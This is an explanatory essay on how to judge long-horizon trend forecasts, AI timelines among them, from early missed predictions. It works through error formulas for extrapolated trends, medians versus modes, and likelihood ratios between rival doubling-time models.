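# How to judge a long-horizon forecast from its short-run record of missed trends

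## What a long-horizon trend forecast claims, and what counts as a miss

A long-horizon forecast is a prediction whose target date lies well beyond the record available to judge it. Demographers, climate scientists, energy analysts and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers all make such forecasts, often by measuring how fast a quantity has been changing and extrapolating. Nobody can score the forecast until its target date, but the underlying model, which is the account of what drives the trend, also implies values for next year and the year after. These interim predictions can be checked sooner, and some of them will be wrong.

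In a made-up case, a forecaster publishes a model at the start of 2025 in which a new industry's output doubles every year, reaching 1,024 times its starting level at the start of 2035. The model predicts 2 times the starting level at the start of 2026 and 4 times at the start of 2027, but output reaches only 1.6 and 2.56 times. A sceptical reader drops the model because output has grown 60% a year, and at that rate the milestone arrives in late 2039. A more patient reader keeps it because industries have slow years. If doubling resumes at the start of 2027, the milestone arrives in August 2035, about eight months late.

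Both readers see the same two misses. A miss is a gap, in either direction, between an interim prediction and the outcome. The readers disagree about the drift, which is the average rate at which the quantity changes per period. The sceptic thinks the drift was never what the forecaster said, while the patient reader thinks something temporarily disturbed it. They may also disagree, without noticing, about what the forecaster claimed.

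### Four kinds of claim

A trend forecast can contain four different claims, and there are historical examples of each. Three of the examples below come from *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), a review of old forecasting exercises for the funder then called Open Philanthropy.

- A level on a date. A 1972 forecast put the concentration of carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by the year 2000.
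- A rate of change. A 1967 forecast had installed power in the European Economic Community growing a hundredfold between 1970 and 2000, which works out at a doubling every four and a half years.
- The date of a milestone. A 1964 forecast had reliable weather forecasts coming into use between 1972 and 1988.
- An end state with no date. The forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario AI 2027 holds that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can, "will eventually be built". The words are from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in January 2026.

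In the made-up case, the forecast level for 2027 is wrong. Whether the forecast growth rate is also wrong depends on where the error came from. Suppose the industry's statisticians had overestimated output in 2025, and the true starting point was 0.64. Output then doubled every year as forecast, from 0.64 to 1.28 to 2.56, but was below the forecast level each year. The milestone still slips by the same eight months. If the forecaster claimed only that the industry will one day be a thousand times larger, the miss does not contradict that claim.

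In its January 2026 post, the AI Futures Project said its members still believed, as they had in April 2025, that AGI will eventually arrive. Over the same nine months, one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved the date by which he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving from 2028 to the end of 2030. It's reasonable to keep the belief while moving the date. But no delay can prove an undated claim wrong, so a forecaster deserves very little credit for one that hasn't failed. A reader who has seen the dated claims fail shouldn't accept the undated one in their place.

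A forecast with a precise date is still hard to score if the event is vague. Muehlhauser treats the carbon dioxide forecast as something one can mark right or wrong, but asks what accuracy counts as "reliable" in the weather forecast. AI forecasts are also ambiguous about which stage they predict. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it measurably changes the economy. They point out that a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 could both be right. Employment figures that showed no major effect in 2031 would not make either forecast a miss.

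### Logarithmic scales and doubling times

Forecasters usually plot fast-growing quantities on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 100 to 200. A quantity with a constant doubling time appears as a straight line on this scale.

The best-known example in AI comes from METR, an evaluation organisation. Its measure, here called the task horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists task horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last is 1,440 times the first, an increase of between ten and eleven doublings. On a chart with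 a linear scale reaching 12 hours, GPT-4's 4 minutes would be too close to zero to see.

A doubling time of *d* months multiplies the task horizon by 2 to the power 12/*d* each year. METR's long-run doubling time of seven months gives growth of about 3.3 times a year, as *METR Time Horizons* notes in a post on METR's 2026 revision. The tenfold yearly growth in that post's headline corresponds to a doubling about every three and a half months. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published alongside AI 2027 in April 2025, put the doubling time at 4.5 months, with an 80% confidence range of 2.5 to 9 months. Over three years, doubling every 9 months multiplies the task horizon by 16, while doubling every 2.5 months multiplies it by more than 20,000.

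The same arithmetic converts a miss in level into a delay, which is the number of doublings between the prediction and the outcome multiplied by the doubling time. Suppose a model implies a task horizon of 20 hours, the measured value is 10, and the doubling time is seven months. The prediction was twice the measured value, or seven months early. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first sounds worse, and people tend to choose the one that suits their side.

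The outcome may itself be measured imprecisely, and a gap between forecast and outcome that is smaller than the measurement error hardly counts as a miss. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for the 12-hour reading runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few that could set an upper bound. That interval spans nearly four doublings, or more than two years of progress at the seven-month pace. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that such capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

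### Medians, modes and intervals

A careful forecaster gives a probability distribution over many values, and reducing it to a single value causes problems. Forethought's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* discusses Kokotajlo's distribution for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its mode, the single most likely year, is 2028. Its median, the date with half the probability on either side, is 2030. Its 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

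The mode and the median differ because the distribution is lopsided, since AI can't arrive earlier than now but can arrive very late. Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by the end of 2028, the most likely year, so he considered it 73% likely that 2028 would pass without the event. Many readers will still score that outcome as a failure, because most people, according to the essay, take a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining".

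Confusing a forecast's most likely year with its median can make an unchanged forecast look revised. The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared its old most likely year with its new median and reported the difference as a delay. In Kokotajlo's distribution the two are two years apart, so the same comparison would show a two-year delay even if his forecast had not changed.

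The problem also arises outside journalism. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process that generated the prices and reported the true average each day. Another, the "pessimist", reported 0.05 every day. The pessimist had the lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because absolute error rewards reporting the median, which in this lopsided distribution was less than half the average. The informed forecaster won easily under squared error, which rewards reporting the average. A judge therefore has to know whether a single number is an average, a median or something else before calling it wrong. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two points of the distribution instead of the median year alone, for instance that surveyed experts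 put a 20% chance on full automation being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

Intervals also change what a miss means. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest task horizon METR would have measured by the end of the year. The median, as Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, restates it, was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. An outcome of 16 hours would have been a third below the median. It would also have been an ordinary result by Cotra's own account, and no reason to think the forecast unsound. An outcome of 100 hours would be another matter, though not a conclusive one, since a 60% interval ought to fail two times in five. (Whether a forecaster's intervals fail as often as they should is the question of calibration.)

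This protection can be too strong. When Lifland revised one of the models behind *Timelines Forecast* in May 2025, its 80% interval for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers ran from 2026 to 2095. That width may well reflect real uncertainty, but almost nothing that happens in the next few years could fall outside the interval, so staying inside it is only weak evidence that the forecast is right.

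Some forecasts of when a milestone will arrive can be scored before it does. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) examines this problem for river floods, where a forecast system looks seven days ahead and the water may still be below the flood mark when the seven days end. The paper proves that one can fairly score medians, and intervals built from percentiles, using only what happened up to the cut-off. No such method exists for the mean, because a few very late arrivals can move it a long way and nobody has seen them by the cut-off.

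Some studies judge forecasts by a fixed tolerance rather than by probabilities, often because the forecasters stated none. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) describes a study by Fye and coworkers that counted a forecast as successful if the gap between the event and its target date was within 30% of the forecast horizon, the time from making the forecast to the target date. The made-up 2025 forecast for 2035 would pass if the milestone arrived between 2032 and 2038. Under this rule, the patient reader's August 2035 is a success and the sceptic's late 2039 is a failure.

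### Why a scenario needs a different test

A scenario describes one path through the future in detail. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland agrees that many of the concrete details in AI 2027 are individually unlikely, as some details of any real future must be. Even likely details are unlikely to all come true. If a scenario contains ten independent events, each with a 70% chance, the chance that all ten happen is less than 3%, and its author should expect about three to fail.

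The dates in a scenario tend to be too early if the author picks the most likely duration for each step, even if every probability is right. Suppose a story needs three steps in a row, and each takes one year with probability 50%, two years with probability 30% and four years with probability 20%. Picking the most likely duration each time puts the end of the story in year three. The chance of finishing by then is one in eight, and the median finish is year six. By contrast, an outcome should come later than a sound median forecast only about half the time.

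*AI 2027* did not use such a mechanical rule to build its timeline, but its scenario was also earlier than the median forecasts. The scenario has a superhuman coder arriving in 2027, which *Timelines Forecast* called one of the most likely years, but the overall medians in that document were 2028, 2030 and 2033, depending on the forecaster. Lifland says in the interview that the team tried to write what they thought most likely on the most important points, so readers can still fairly criticize the scenario on those points and ignore the decorative ones.

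### Two simple answers

People who argue over an early miss mostly say either "a miss is a miss" or "it is only noise at this horizon". Neither reply includes a threshold for how large a miss must be before it matters, but there is a serious case for each.

The main argument for "a miss is a miss" is that the interim predictions and the long-run forecast come from the same model. If the drift is wrong, the error compounds. In the made-up case, growth of 60% instead of 100% leaves output in 2035 at about 110, where the model had 1,024. The early record is also the only test anyone will get for years. A forecaster who dismisses failures as noise shouldn't get credit for successes, and it is always possible to find some special reason why this year didn't count. For example, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show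 AI handling much shorter real-world tasks than AI 2027 or extrapolations of METR's chart imply, that the gap is growing, and that it is time to update. A growing gap would result from a wrong drift but not from a single bad year.

The case for "only noise" is that even a sound forecaster can say little with confidence about any one year. Fye and coworkers found that even forecasts one to five years ahead succeeded only 38 to 39% of the time under their tolerance rule, so an early failure is the usual result and can't by itself identify the bad models. The same study found 14% success beyond ten years, however, which is a reason to doubt the long-run date as well. An early failure can also be weak evidence because the competing forecasts gave it similar odds. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from November 2025, takes the AI company Anthropic to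 have given "powerful AI" about a 50% chance of arriving by early 2027; the post's own estimate is 6%. If it fails to arrive, that outcome was 94% likely on the post's estimate and 50% likely on Anthropic's, which favours the post's estimate by a factor of less than two. The post accordingly advises against updating too much on that one failure, though it also insists that those who made the prediction admit it failed.

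Someone who abandons a model after each bad year will also abandon some good ones, and may do so at the wrong moment. The AI 2027 team moved its dates later during 2025 as progress fell behind the scenario. In the same month as Naam's essay, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027. They based this forecast, which is still untested, on METR's estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, whereas Naam looked at the length of tasks that AI completes in ordinary work at other companies.

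## How far a sound forecast should be expected to miss

Even a forecaster with the right underlying model will miss, because the quantity fluctuates from year to year and the forecaster had to estimate its drift from a limited record. The expected error is the typical size of the miss at a given forecast horizon if the model is right. It can be surprisingly large, and it depends on whether the effect of a bad year wears off, which is rarely clear from the early record.

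### Disturbances that fade and disturbances that accumulate

Suppose a quantity follows a fixed trend line on a logarithmic scale, with each year's value a little above or below it. Next year's value will still fall near that line, whatever happened this year. Statisticians call such a series trend-stationary. In a random walk with drift, each year's value is instead last year's value plus a constant drift and a new shock. Nothing pulls the series back to its old line, so every shock moves the whole future path.

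In the made-up industry from the previous section, output grew 60% in the first year instead of doubling. If the disturbance fades, as it would around a fixed trend line, output catches up with the line and the forecast for 2035 is still 1,024. If the disturbance lasts, as it would in a random walk, doubling resumes from the lower level. The forecast for 2035 then falls by 20% to 819, and output reaches each later level about four months late. The patient reader expected doubling to resume from wherever output had got to, and so was assuming a random walk, perhaps without noticing.

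Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, work out the expected error in each case. If the forecaster knows the trend line exactly, the error at any horizon is just that year's disturbance, so a forecast for ten years ahead is as accurate, on average, as one for next year. In a random walk with a known drift, the variance of the error (its average squared size) grows in proportion to the horizon, so the typical error is three times as large at nine years as at one.

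Real forecasters have to estimate the slope. Suppose a 20-year record has yearly disturbances of 0.3 in natural logarithms, where a change of 0.1 is about 10% and 0.69 is a doubling. Clements and Hendry's formulas then give a typical one-year error of a factor of 1.4, whether the series varies around a fixed line or follows a random walk. At ten years, the typical error is a factor of 1.5 around the fixed line and 3.2 in the random walk. Two forecasters could therefore miss by the same amount in the first year, and both be right about the drift, while one should expect much larger errors later.

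A miss also changes the estimate of the drift. Suppose the industry's output had doubled in each of the five years before the forecast. After the 20% miss in the first year, a forecaster who refits a straight line to the whole record gets about 745 for 2035. One who averages the six yearly changes, as suits a random walk, and projects from the latest value gets 586, more than 40% below the original long-run forecast. Clements and Hendry confirm an earlier result by Sampson that estimating the slope from a record of fixed length eventually makes the error variance grow with the square of the forecast horizon in both models.

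Choosing the wrong model can make a forecaster badly overconfident. In simulations with records of 100 periods, Clements and Hendry fitted straight lines to random walks. The regression's standard error for the growth rate was about a twelfth of the actual spread of the estimates. Anyone who draws a line through a logarithmic chart and quotes the regression's error bars risks the same mistake.

It is hard to tell which kind a series is, even with good data. In 2009 the incoming Obama administration forecast a strong recovery from the recession, with national output rising 15.6% from 2008 to 2013. The economist Greg Mankiw doubted it, arguing that shocks to output may be permanent. Brad DeLong and Paul Krugman replied that the shocks behind this recession were temporary. When the 2013 figures came in, the Money Illusion blog post *The forces of evil easily triumph over Krugman and DeLong*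 declared that Mankiw had won "by a landslide".

One recession can't show which model is right, since a permanent shock can hit a series that usually returns to trend. Cushman (2016), in *A Unit Root in Postwar U.S. Real GDP Still Cannot Be Rejected*, counted 33 published tests on postwar US output, of which 12 rejected the accumulating model. After correcting for the number of tests and their tendency to reject too often, Cushman found that 60 years of quarterly data did not rule the model out, though this doesn't show that it is true. But models with permanent shocks usually forecast better, especially in the recoveries from seven postwar recessions, and the most accurate model overall allowed for both permanent and temporary shocks.

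Both kinds of disturbance can also occur in one dataset. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) studied the costs of a solar installation other than the panels, including labour and permits. They treat the world average as a declining trend whose shocks accumulate. A country's deviation from that average fades, with about 85% left after one year, which implies 44% after five and 20% after ten. If a forecast missed because installation in one country was unusually expensive this year, the forecaster should change the ten-year forecast only slightly. If it missed because the world average was surprising, the forecaster should carry the whole miss forward.

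### The error formula, step by step

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived the expected error for a forecaster who treats the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Their method applies equally to a quantity that grows. Each year's change is the drift plus a shock, and the shocks are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation *K*. The forecaster averages the last *m* yearly changes to estimate the drift, then projects it *t* years ahead from the latest value. Subtracting the forecast from the outcome leaves two pieces:

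error = *t* × (true drift − estimated drift) + the sum of the next *t* shocks

The second piece is luck that hasn't happened yet. Variances of independent shocks add up, so its variance is *tK*². The first piece comes from luck that has already happened and that the forecaster has mistaken for drift. An average of *m* changes has a variance of *K*²/*m*, and projecting it over *t* years multiplies the variance by *t*², which gives *t*²*K*²/*m*. Past shocks are independent of future ones, so the two variances add:

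average squared error = *K*² × (*t* + *t*²/*m*)

At short horizons, shocks cause most of the forecast error. Shocks and the misestimated drift contribute equally when the horizon is as long as the past record, and the misestimated drift contributes more at longer horizons.

The forecaster doesn't know *K* either, and has to estimate it from the same *m* changes. A short record will sometimes be unusually calm and suggest far too little noise. When Farmer and Lafond divide the error by the estimated noise, the result follows Student's *t* distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal, and its average square is larger by a factor of (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). The final formula is therefore

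average squared error ÷ estimated *K*² = (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*t* + *t*²/*m*)

With five past changes and an estimated yearly noise of 0.3, the first factor is 4/2, or 2. One year ahead, the bracket is 1.2, so the average squared error is 2 × 1.2 × 0.09, or about 0.22. Its square root is about 0.46, which converts from logarithms to a typical error of a factor of 1.6. Ten years ahead, the bracket is 10 plus 20, or 30. The square root of the average squared error is then about 2.3, and the typical error is a factor of 10.

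The table gives this typical error, as a factor, for the same noise and three lengths of record.

| Years ahead | 5 past changes | 15 past changes | 30 past changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.8 | 3.1 |

A longer record improves the ten-year forecast much more than next year's. Even an unlimited record would leave the error from future shocks, which alone amounts to a factor of about 2.6 at ten years.

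"Typical" here means the root mean square, so rare enormous errors increase it. With five past changes, half of all errors are within a factor of 1.3 at one year and 3.4 at ten years. One in twenty exceeds a factor of 2.5 at one year and nearly 100 at ten years.

Now suppose the drift is 0.4 a year, so that the forecast is for annual growth of 49%. The typical first-year error of 0.46 is larger than the predicted change. Under the formula's distribution, the quantity has about a one-in-seven chance of falling in the first year, even though the model is right. A critic who saw a decline after a forecast of growth would find it hard to believe that the model was right.

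At ten years the predicted change is 4.0 and the typical error is 2.3, or 58% of the predicted change. The error is larger than at shorter horizons, but smaller relative to the prediction. With five past changes, the typical error levels off at about 47% of the predicted change, because the part that comes from misestimating the drift grows as fast as the prediction. Dividing the ten-year error by the drift shows that the typical forecast is early or late by nearly six years.

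A forecaster who published a much narrower range still has to be judged on that range. The formula describes how far a simple extrapolation should be expected to miss, and by publishing a narrower range, the forecaster claimed to know more than that.

### Testing the formula on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, or forecasting from past dates with only the data available then. They started with 66 cost series, for goods ranging from transistors and DNA sequencing to milk and polystyrene, and kept the 53 with a statistically significant improvement. From every date with five earlier changes on record, they forecast every later year in the series. This produced 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for up to 20 years ahead.

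The forecasts overlap heavily, so they amount to much less evidence than 6,391 separate trials. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by simulating thousands of artificial datasets with the same structure and checking whether the real errors fell within the simulated range.

The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as *t* + *t*²/*m* implies, but with independent shocks the formula predicted average squared errors about half as large as the real ones. To match the real errors, Farmer and Lafond had to let shocks carry over, so that each year's change includes a new shock plus 0.63 of the previous year's shock. This autocorrelation makes bad years come in runs. In the worked example, it raises the typical ten-year error from a factor of 10 to about 20, though their approximation is rough for a record of only five changes.

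The value of 0.63 needs some caution because Farmer and Lafond chose it to fit the errors. When they estimated the carry-over directly from the cost series, the average was only 0.25, and a model with that value failed their statistical test. The extra autocorrelation may therefore reflect something else. They say they can't tell whether the model is correctly specified, because most of the series are too short. The test is better evidence for the way errors grow than for any particular account of the noise.

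Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant tendency to be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, but few series run long enough to test this.

They also found that faster-improving technologies are noisier. Across the 53 technologies, the yearly noise was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement, a line that explained 87% of the variation. Milk improved by 0.02 a year with noise of 0.02, while DNA sequencing improved by 0.84 with noise of 0.83. At a drift of 0.4 the line gives noise of 0.32, so the worked example is roughly typical of a technology improving that quickly. Farmer and Lafond know of no prior reason to expect this pattern, but they suggest that investors may be trading risk against return, or that fast improvement amplifies fluctuations.

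Forecasts in a fast-moving field should therefore be allowed larger misses in level, but hardly any larger misses in time. With a five-year record, the line implies that a typical ten-year forecast is early or late by about six years if costs halve every year, and by about seven if they fall 10% a year.

### Dropped series, breaks and the choice of model

The 13 series that Farmer and Lafond dropped include crude oil, corn, cane sugar and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 0.13 a year. They chose which series to drop by looking at the complete data, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen. Someone choosing promising technologies in 1970 would have picked some that later stalled.

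Even with this selection, the results are good evidence about the size of errors when improvement persists, but they are weaker evidence that it will persist. The formula for the error doesn't contain the drift, so a technology that never improved could fit it just as well as one that always did. Series that improved for a while and then stopped are more of a concern, since they would produce unusually large errors and would also be more likely to fail the test for significant improvement. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they repeated the analysis with random halves of the data, but they drew those halves from the 53 series left after selection, so the check can't detect this problem.

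A structural break is a lasting change in the drift. If growth drops from 0.4 a year to 0.2 just after the forecast, the forecast is too high by 0.2 after one year and by 2.0 after ten, not counting other noise. Clements and Hendry think such breaks are probably one of the main causes of forecast failure. Farmer and Lafond didn't model breaks, but their data contain several clear ones. Their hindcasts covered those periods, so the measured errors include the breaks' effects. They conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to prevent forecasting.

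That seems right for technologies on average. But when there is a specific reason to expect a break in a particular technology's trend, such as an input that is about to run out, the average frequency of breaks across chemicals and televisions is a poor guide.

Forecasters can also extrapolate from cumulative production instead of time. Under Wright's law, also called the experience curve, a product's cost falls by a constant proportion each time its cumulative production doubles. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) ran the same kind of hindcasts on 51 products. The experience curve did only slightly better than extrapolating over time, even though they gave it the actual future production, which a real forecaster would have to guess.

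They explain this by noting that cumulative production usually grows at a nearly steady exponential rate. Each year then adds about the same amount of experience on a logarithmic scale, so the two methods give nearly the same forecast and error formula. They differ when production speeds up or slows down. In Lafond and colleagues' version of the formula, the part of the squared error due to misestimation grows with the square of the ratio of future to past production growth. If production is about to grow twice as fast as it did during the record, that part quadruples. A forecast of a trend that depends on accelerating inputs therefore has a larger expected error than the trend's past steadiness suggests.

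Neither formula accounts for the error from choosing the wrong model structure. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) examined the cost of electrolysis equipment, which splits water to make hydrogen. Modellers can reasonably disagree about whether experience in one region, or with one variant of the equipment, lowers costs for the others. Their choices gave materially different projections even at the same assumed learning rate. When several models are defensible, the expected error from any one of them understates how far a sound forecast could miss.

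Real forecasts have held up reasonably well so far. Baumgärtner and Farmer report that later renewable energy costs have typically stayed within the method's 95% intervals. This is a fairly weak test, because the intervals are wide and Farmer helped invent the method, but many rival forecasts of the same costs were much too high.

### Why more frequent measurement does little for the drift

Measuring more often does almost nothing to improve an estimate of drift from a short record. The economist Robert Merton showed why for the stock market in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market* (1980). The paper treats the logarithm of the market's value as a random walk with drift, observed over *h* years. The estimated drift is the total change divided by *h*, and its variance is the yearly variance divided by *h*, regardless of the number of observations.

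This is because averaging the monthly changes means adding them up, which cancels every reading except the first and the last. Taking readings daily or hourly would leave the same two.

Merton gives typical values of 0.10 for the market's yearly drift and 0.04 for its yearly variance, so the yearly standard deviation is 0.2. After four years, the standard error of the estimated drift is 0.10, as large as the drift. After the 52 years of data that Merton had, it is still about 0.028, and a 95% interval would run from roughly 0.05 to 0.15. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 400 years of data. Merton also found that removing three years from a 16-year record changed one simple estimate of the market's return above the risk-free rate by 44%.

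More frequent readings do improve an estimate of the noise. Merton calculates that, over the same calendar period, the standard error of a variance estimate is about nineteen times as large with yearly data as with daily data. Sampling more often helps only up to a point, because many shares don't trade at the very end of the day. Daily changes in a market index therefore pick up a spurious autocorrelation, and a naive estimate of the variance comes out too low.

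If the monthly shocks are independent, replacing the five yearly changes in the worked example with 60 monthly ones would give a much more precise estimate of the size of the noise. The forecast would then need almost no allowance for uncertainty about the noise, and its typical ten-year error would fall from a factor of 10 to about 5. Two-thirds of the remaining squared error comes from misestimating the drift, and monthly data don't reduce that part. A chart with many points can therefore look like strong evidence for a trend even though it covers only a few years.

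The remaining option is to use older data, which helps only if they come from the same process. Merton warns that a return may not stay constant for decades. For technology costs, however, Farmer and Lafond found that errors kept falling as they lengthened the record from 4 past changes to 16, roughly as they would if the drift were stable.

The same limit applies to anyone checking a forecast after publication. Suppose a forecaster claims a drift of 0.4 a year, a critic claims 0.2, and the yearly noise is 0.3. After three years the standard error of the measured drift is 0.17, so the two claims are little more than one standard error apart. They are two standard errors apart only after nine years, when a ten-year forecast has one year left to run. Any earlier verdict must use likelihood ratios, which compare how probable the misses so far would be under each claim.

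## When a miss counts against the underlying model

A miss is evidence against a model only to the extent that a rival model made the outcome more probable. Suppose a forecaster's model gave this year's poor result a 10% chance. If the competing models also gave it 10%, the result was surprising but favors none of them. If one of them gave it 40%, the odds of that model relative to the forecaster's increase by a factor of four.

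The factor of four is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the outcome under one model divided by its probability under a rival. According to the philosopher Ian Hacking's law of likelihood, as stated in *From Likelihood to Plausibility* (2013), an observation supports one hypothesis over another if and only if it was more probable under the first, and the ratio measures the strength of the support. The statistician Richard Royall, who defended the law, suggested treating a ratio of 8 as moderate evidence and 32 as strong. *A Likelihood Perspective on Dose-Finding Study Designs in Oncology* (2023) reports these benchmarks and adds that they merely help people communicate.

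Two readers can agree on how strong the evidence from a miss is and still favour different models, because they started with different odds. Each reader updates by multiplying their old odds between the two models by the ratio. If the ratio is 8 to 1 in favour of the rival, a reader who started at even odds now favours the rival by 8 to 1. A reader who started at 20 to 1 in favour of the forecaster's model still favours it by 2.5 to 1.

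### Two doubling times and one index

Suppose an invented index starts at 1. In a slow model it doubles every seven months, and in a fast model every four. These doubling times are close to rival estimates for AI task horizons. After a year, the slow model implies 12/7, or 1.71, doublings and a value of 3.3, while the fast model implies three doublings and a value of 8. The index's actual value is 3.3, which matches the slow model.

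The strength of this evidence depends on how far the index normally strays from the true trend. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one doubling, so that readings at half or twice the true trend are ordinary. The height of a normal curve *z* standard deviations from its centre is proportional to *e* to the power −*z*²/2. The reading is at the centre of the slow model's curve, where the relative height is 1, and 1.29 doublings from the centre of the fast model's curve, where the relative height is *e* to the power −0.83, or 0.44. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/0.44, or about 2.3 to 1 in favour of the slow model.

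The miss is weak evidence against the fast model, even though the index reached less than half of what that model predicted. A reader who began at even odds between the fast and slow models should now give the slow model about a 70% chance.

Suppose that after two years the index is still exactly on the slower line. The models are now 2.57 doublings apart. If the noise is a passing disturbance around a fixed trend, its standard deviation is still one doubling, and the ratio is *e* to the power 2.57²/2, or about 27 to 1. If yearly shocks of the same size accumulate, as in a random walk, the variance after two years is twice as large, so the exponent is halved and the ratio is only about 5 to 1.

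| Years | Gap between the models, in doublings | Ratio if the noise stays constant | Ratio if yearly shocks accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.29 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.57 | 27 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 3.86 | 1,700 | 12 |
| 4 | 5.14 | 550,000 | 27 |

The same data can therefore be close to strong evidence or short of moderate, depending on the noise model. Someone who reports "27 to 1 against the fast model" has assumed that the effects of bad years fade, which the previous section showed is hard to establish from a short record. The largest figures in the table also depend on the assumed noise model, so odds of 550,000 to 1 are not credible if that model has, say, a one in ten chance of being wrong.

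The table uses only the latest reading. *On the Logic (plus some history and philosophy) of Statistical Tests* (2018) explains that the ratios from successive observations multiply when the observations are independent. If the noise is constant and each year's disturbance is new, the two readings together give a ratio of 2.3 times 27, or about 62 to 1. If shocks accumulate, the yearly changes are the independent quantities. Each change gives a ratio of 2.3 to 1, and their product is the 5.2 already in the table, so the first-year reading adds nothing once the second-year reading is known.

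The assumed size of the noise matters as much as its type. If the standard deviation were half a doubling, the first year alone would count 27 to 1 against the fast model. If it were two doublings, the ratio would be 1.2 to 1, which is almost no evidence. A defender of the fast model therefore has a motive to claim, after a miss, that the index was always very noisy.

Assuming more noise helps the fast model less than one might expect, because spreading probability over more outcomes leaves less for each one. If the fast model's defender raises the model's noise from one doubling to two while the slow model keeps its original noise, the first-year ratio against the fast model rises slightly, from 2.3 to 2.5. The second-year ratio falls from 27 to about 4.6, so the extra noise helps there, but the evidence still favors the slow model.

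### Which rival

The law of likelihood applies to pairs of models, so the same result can support a model against one rival and count against it when compared with another. Suppose the index had ended the first year at 1.6, half of what the slow model predicted. Despite this large miss, the likelihood ratio favouring the slow model over the fast one would have risen from 2.3 to about 8, because the fast model did even worse. But a third model with no growth would have had a slightly higher likelihood than the slow model.

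Critics of a forecast often claim only that growth is slower than the forecaster said, without naming a specific rival. That claim covers many possible doubling times, and Royall held that the law of likelihood does not apply to such composite hypotheses. *A Likelihood Perspective on Dose-Finding Study Designs in Oncology* describes a proposed extension that gives a composite hypothesis the likelihood of its best-fitting member. This favors the critic, who can pick the rival after seeing the data. In the example, the data lie exactly on the slower line, so no other doubling time fits better. With the same noise, the first year's data therefore cannot favor any rival doubling time over the forecast by more than 2.3 to 1.

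A more extreme critic could propose that the outcome was bound to happen exactly as it did. This hypothesis gives the data a probability of 1, so it seems better supported than any model that allows for chance. *The likelihood principle does not entail a 'sure thing'* (2015) rejects this inference because the law of likelihood only compares parameter values within one statistical model. But the same restriction prevents forecasters from using the law to judge whether noise fades or accumulates if they treat these as two separate statistical models. Someone who uses prior probabilities can instead reject the critic's hypothesis because an explanation written to fit one year's data had a negligible probability beforehand.

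Critics can also wait for a bad year before rejecting a model. *On the Logic (plus some history and philosophy) of Statistical Tests* cites a result from Robbins (1970) that limits how often this works if they name the rival in advance. When a model is correct, the probability that the likelihood ratio against it ever exceeds a threshold *s* is at most 1/*s*. A critic who checks every month for decades therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever seeing a ratio above 20 against a correct model. For a ratio of 2.3 the limit is 43%, so a critic who accepts a ratio that low could often find one.

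### How ten misses can amount to one

Suppose the forecaster publishes the index for ten regions, and after a year all ten lie exactly on the slower line. If the regional errors were independent, the ratios would multiply to nearly 3,900 to 1. But if one recession held back all ten regions, the ten misses amount to little more than one mistake.

One can work out how much ten such misses are worth. Give each error a variance of 1 and let every pair have a correlation *r* of 0.8. The variance of their sum is 10 for the errors themselves plus 0.8 for each of the 90 ordered pairs, or 82 in all. Dividing by 10² gives an average with a variance of 0.82. The average of *n* independent errors would have a variance of 1/*n*, so ten correlated errors are as informative as 1/0.82, or about 1.2, independent ones. In general the effective number is

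*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

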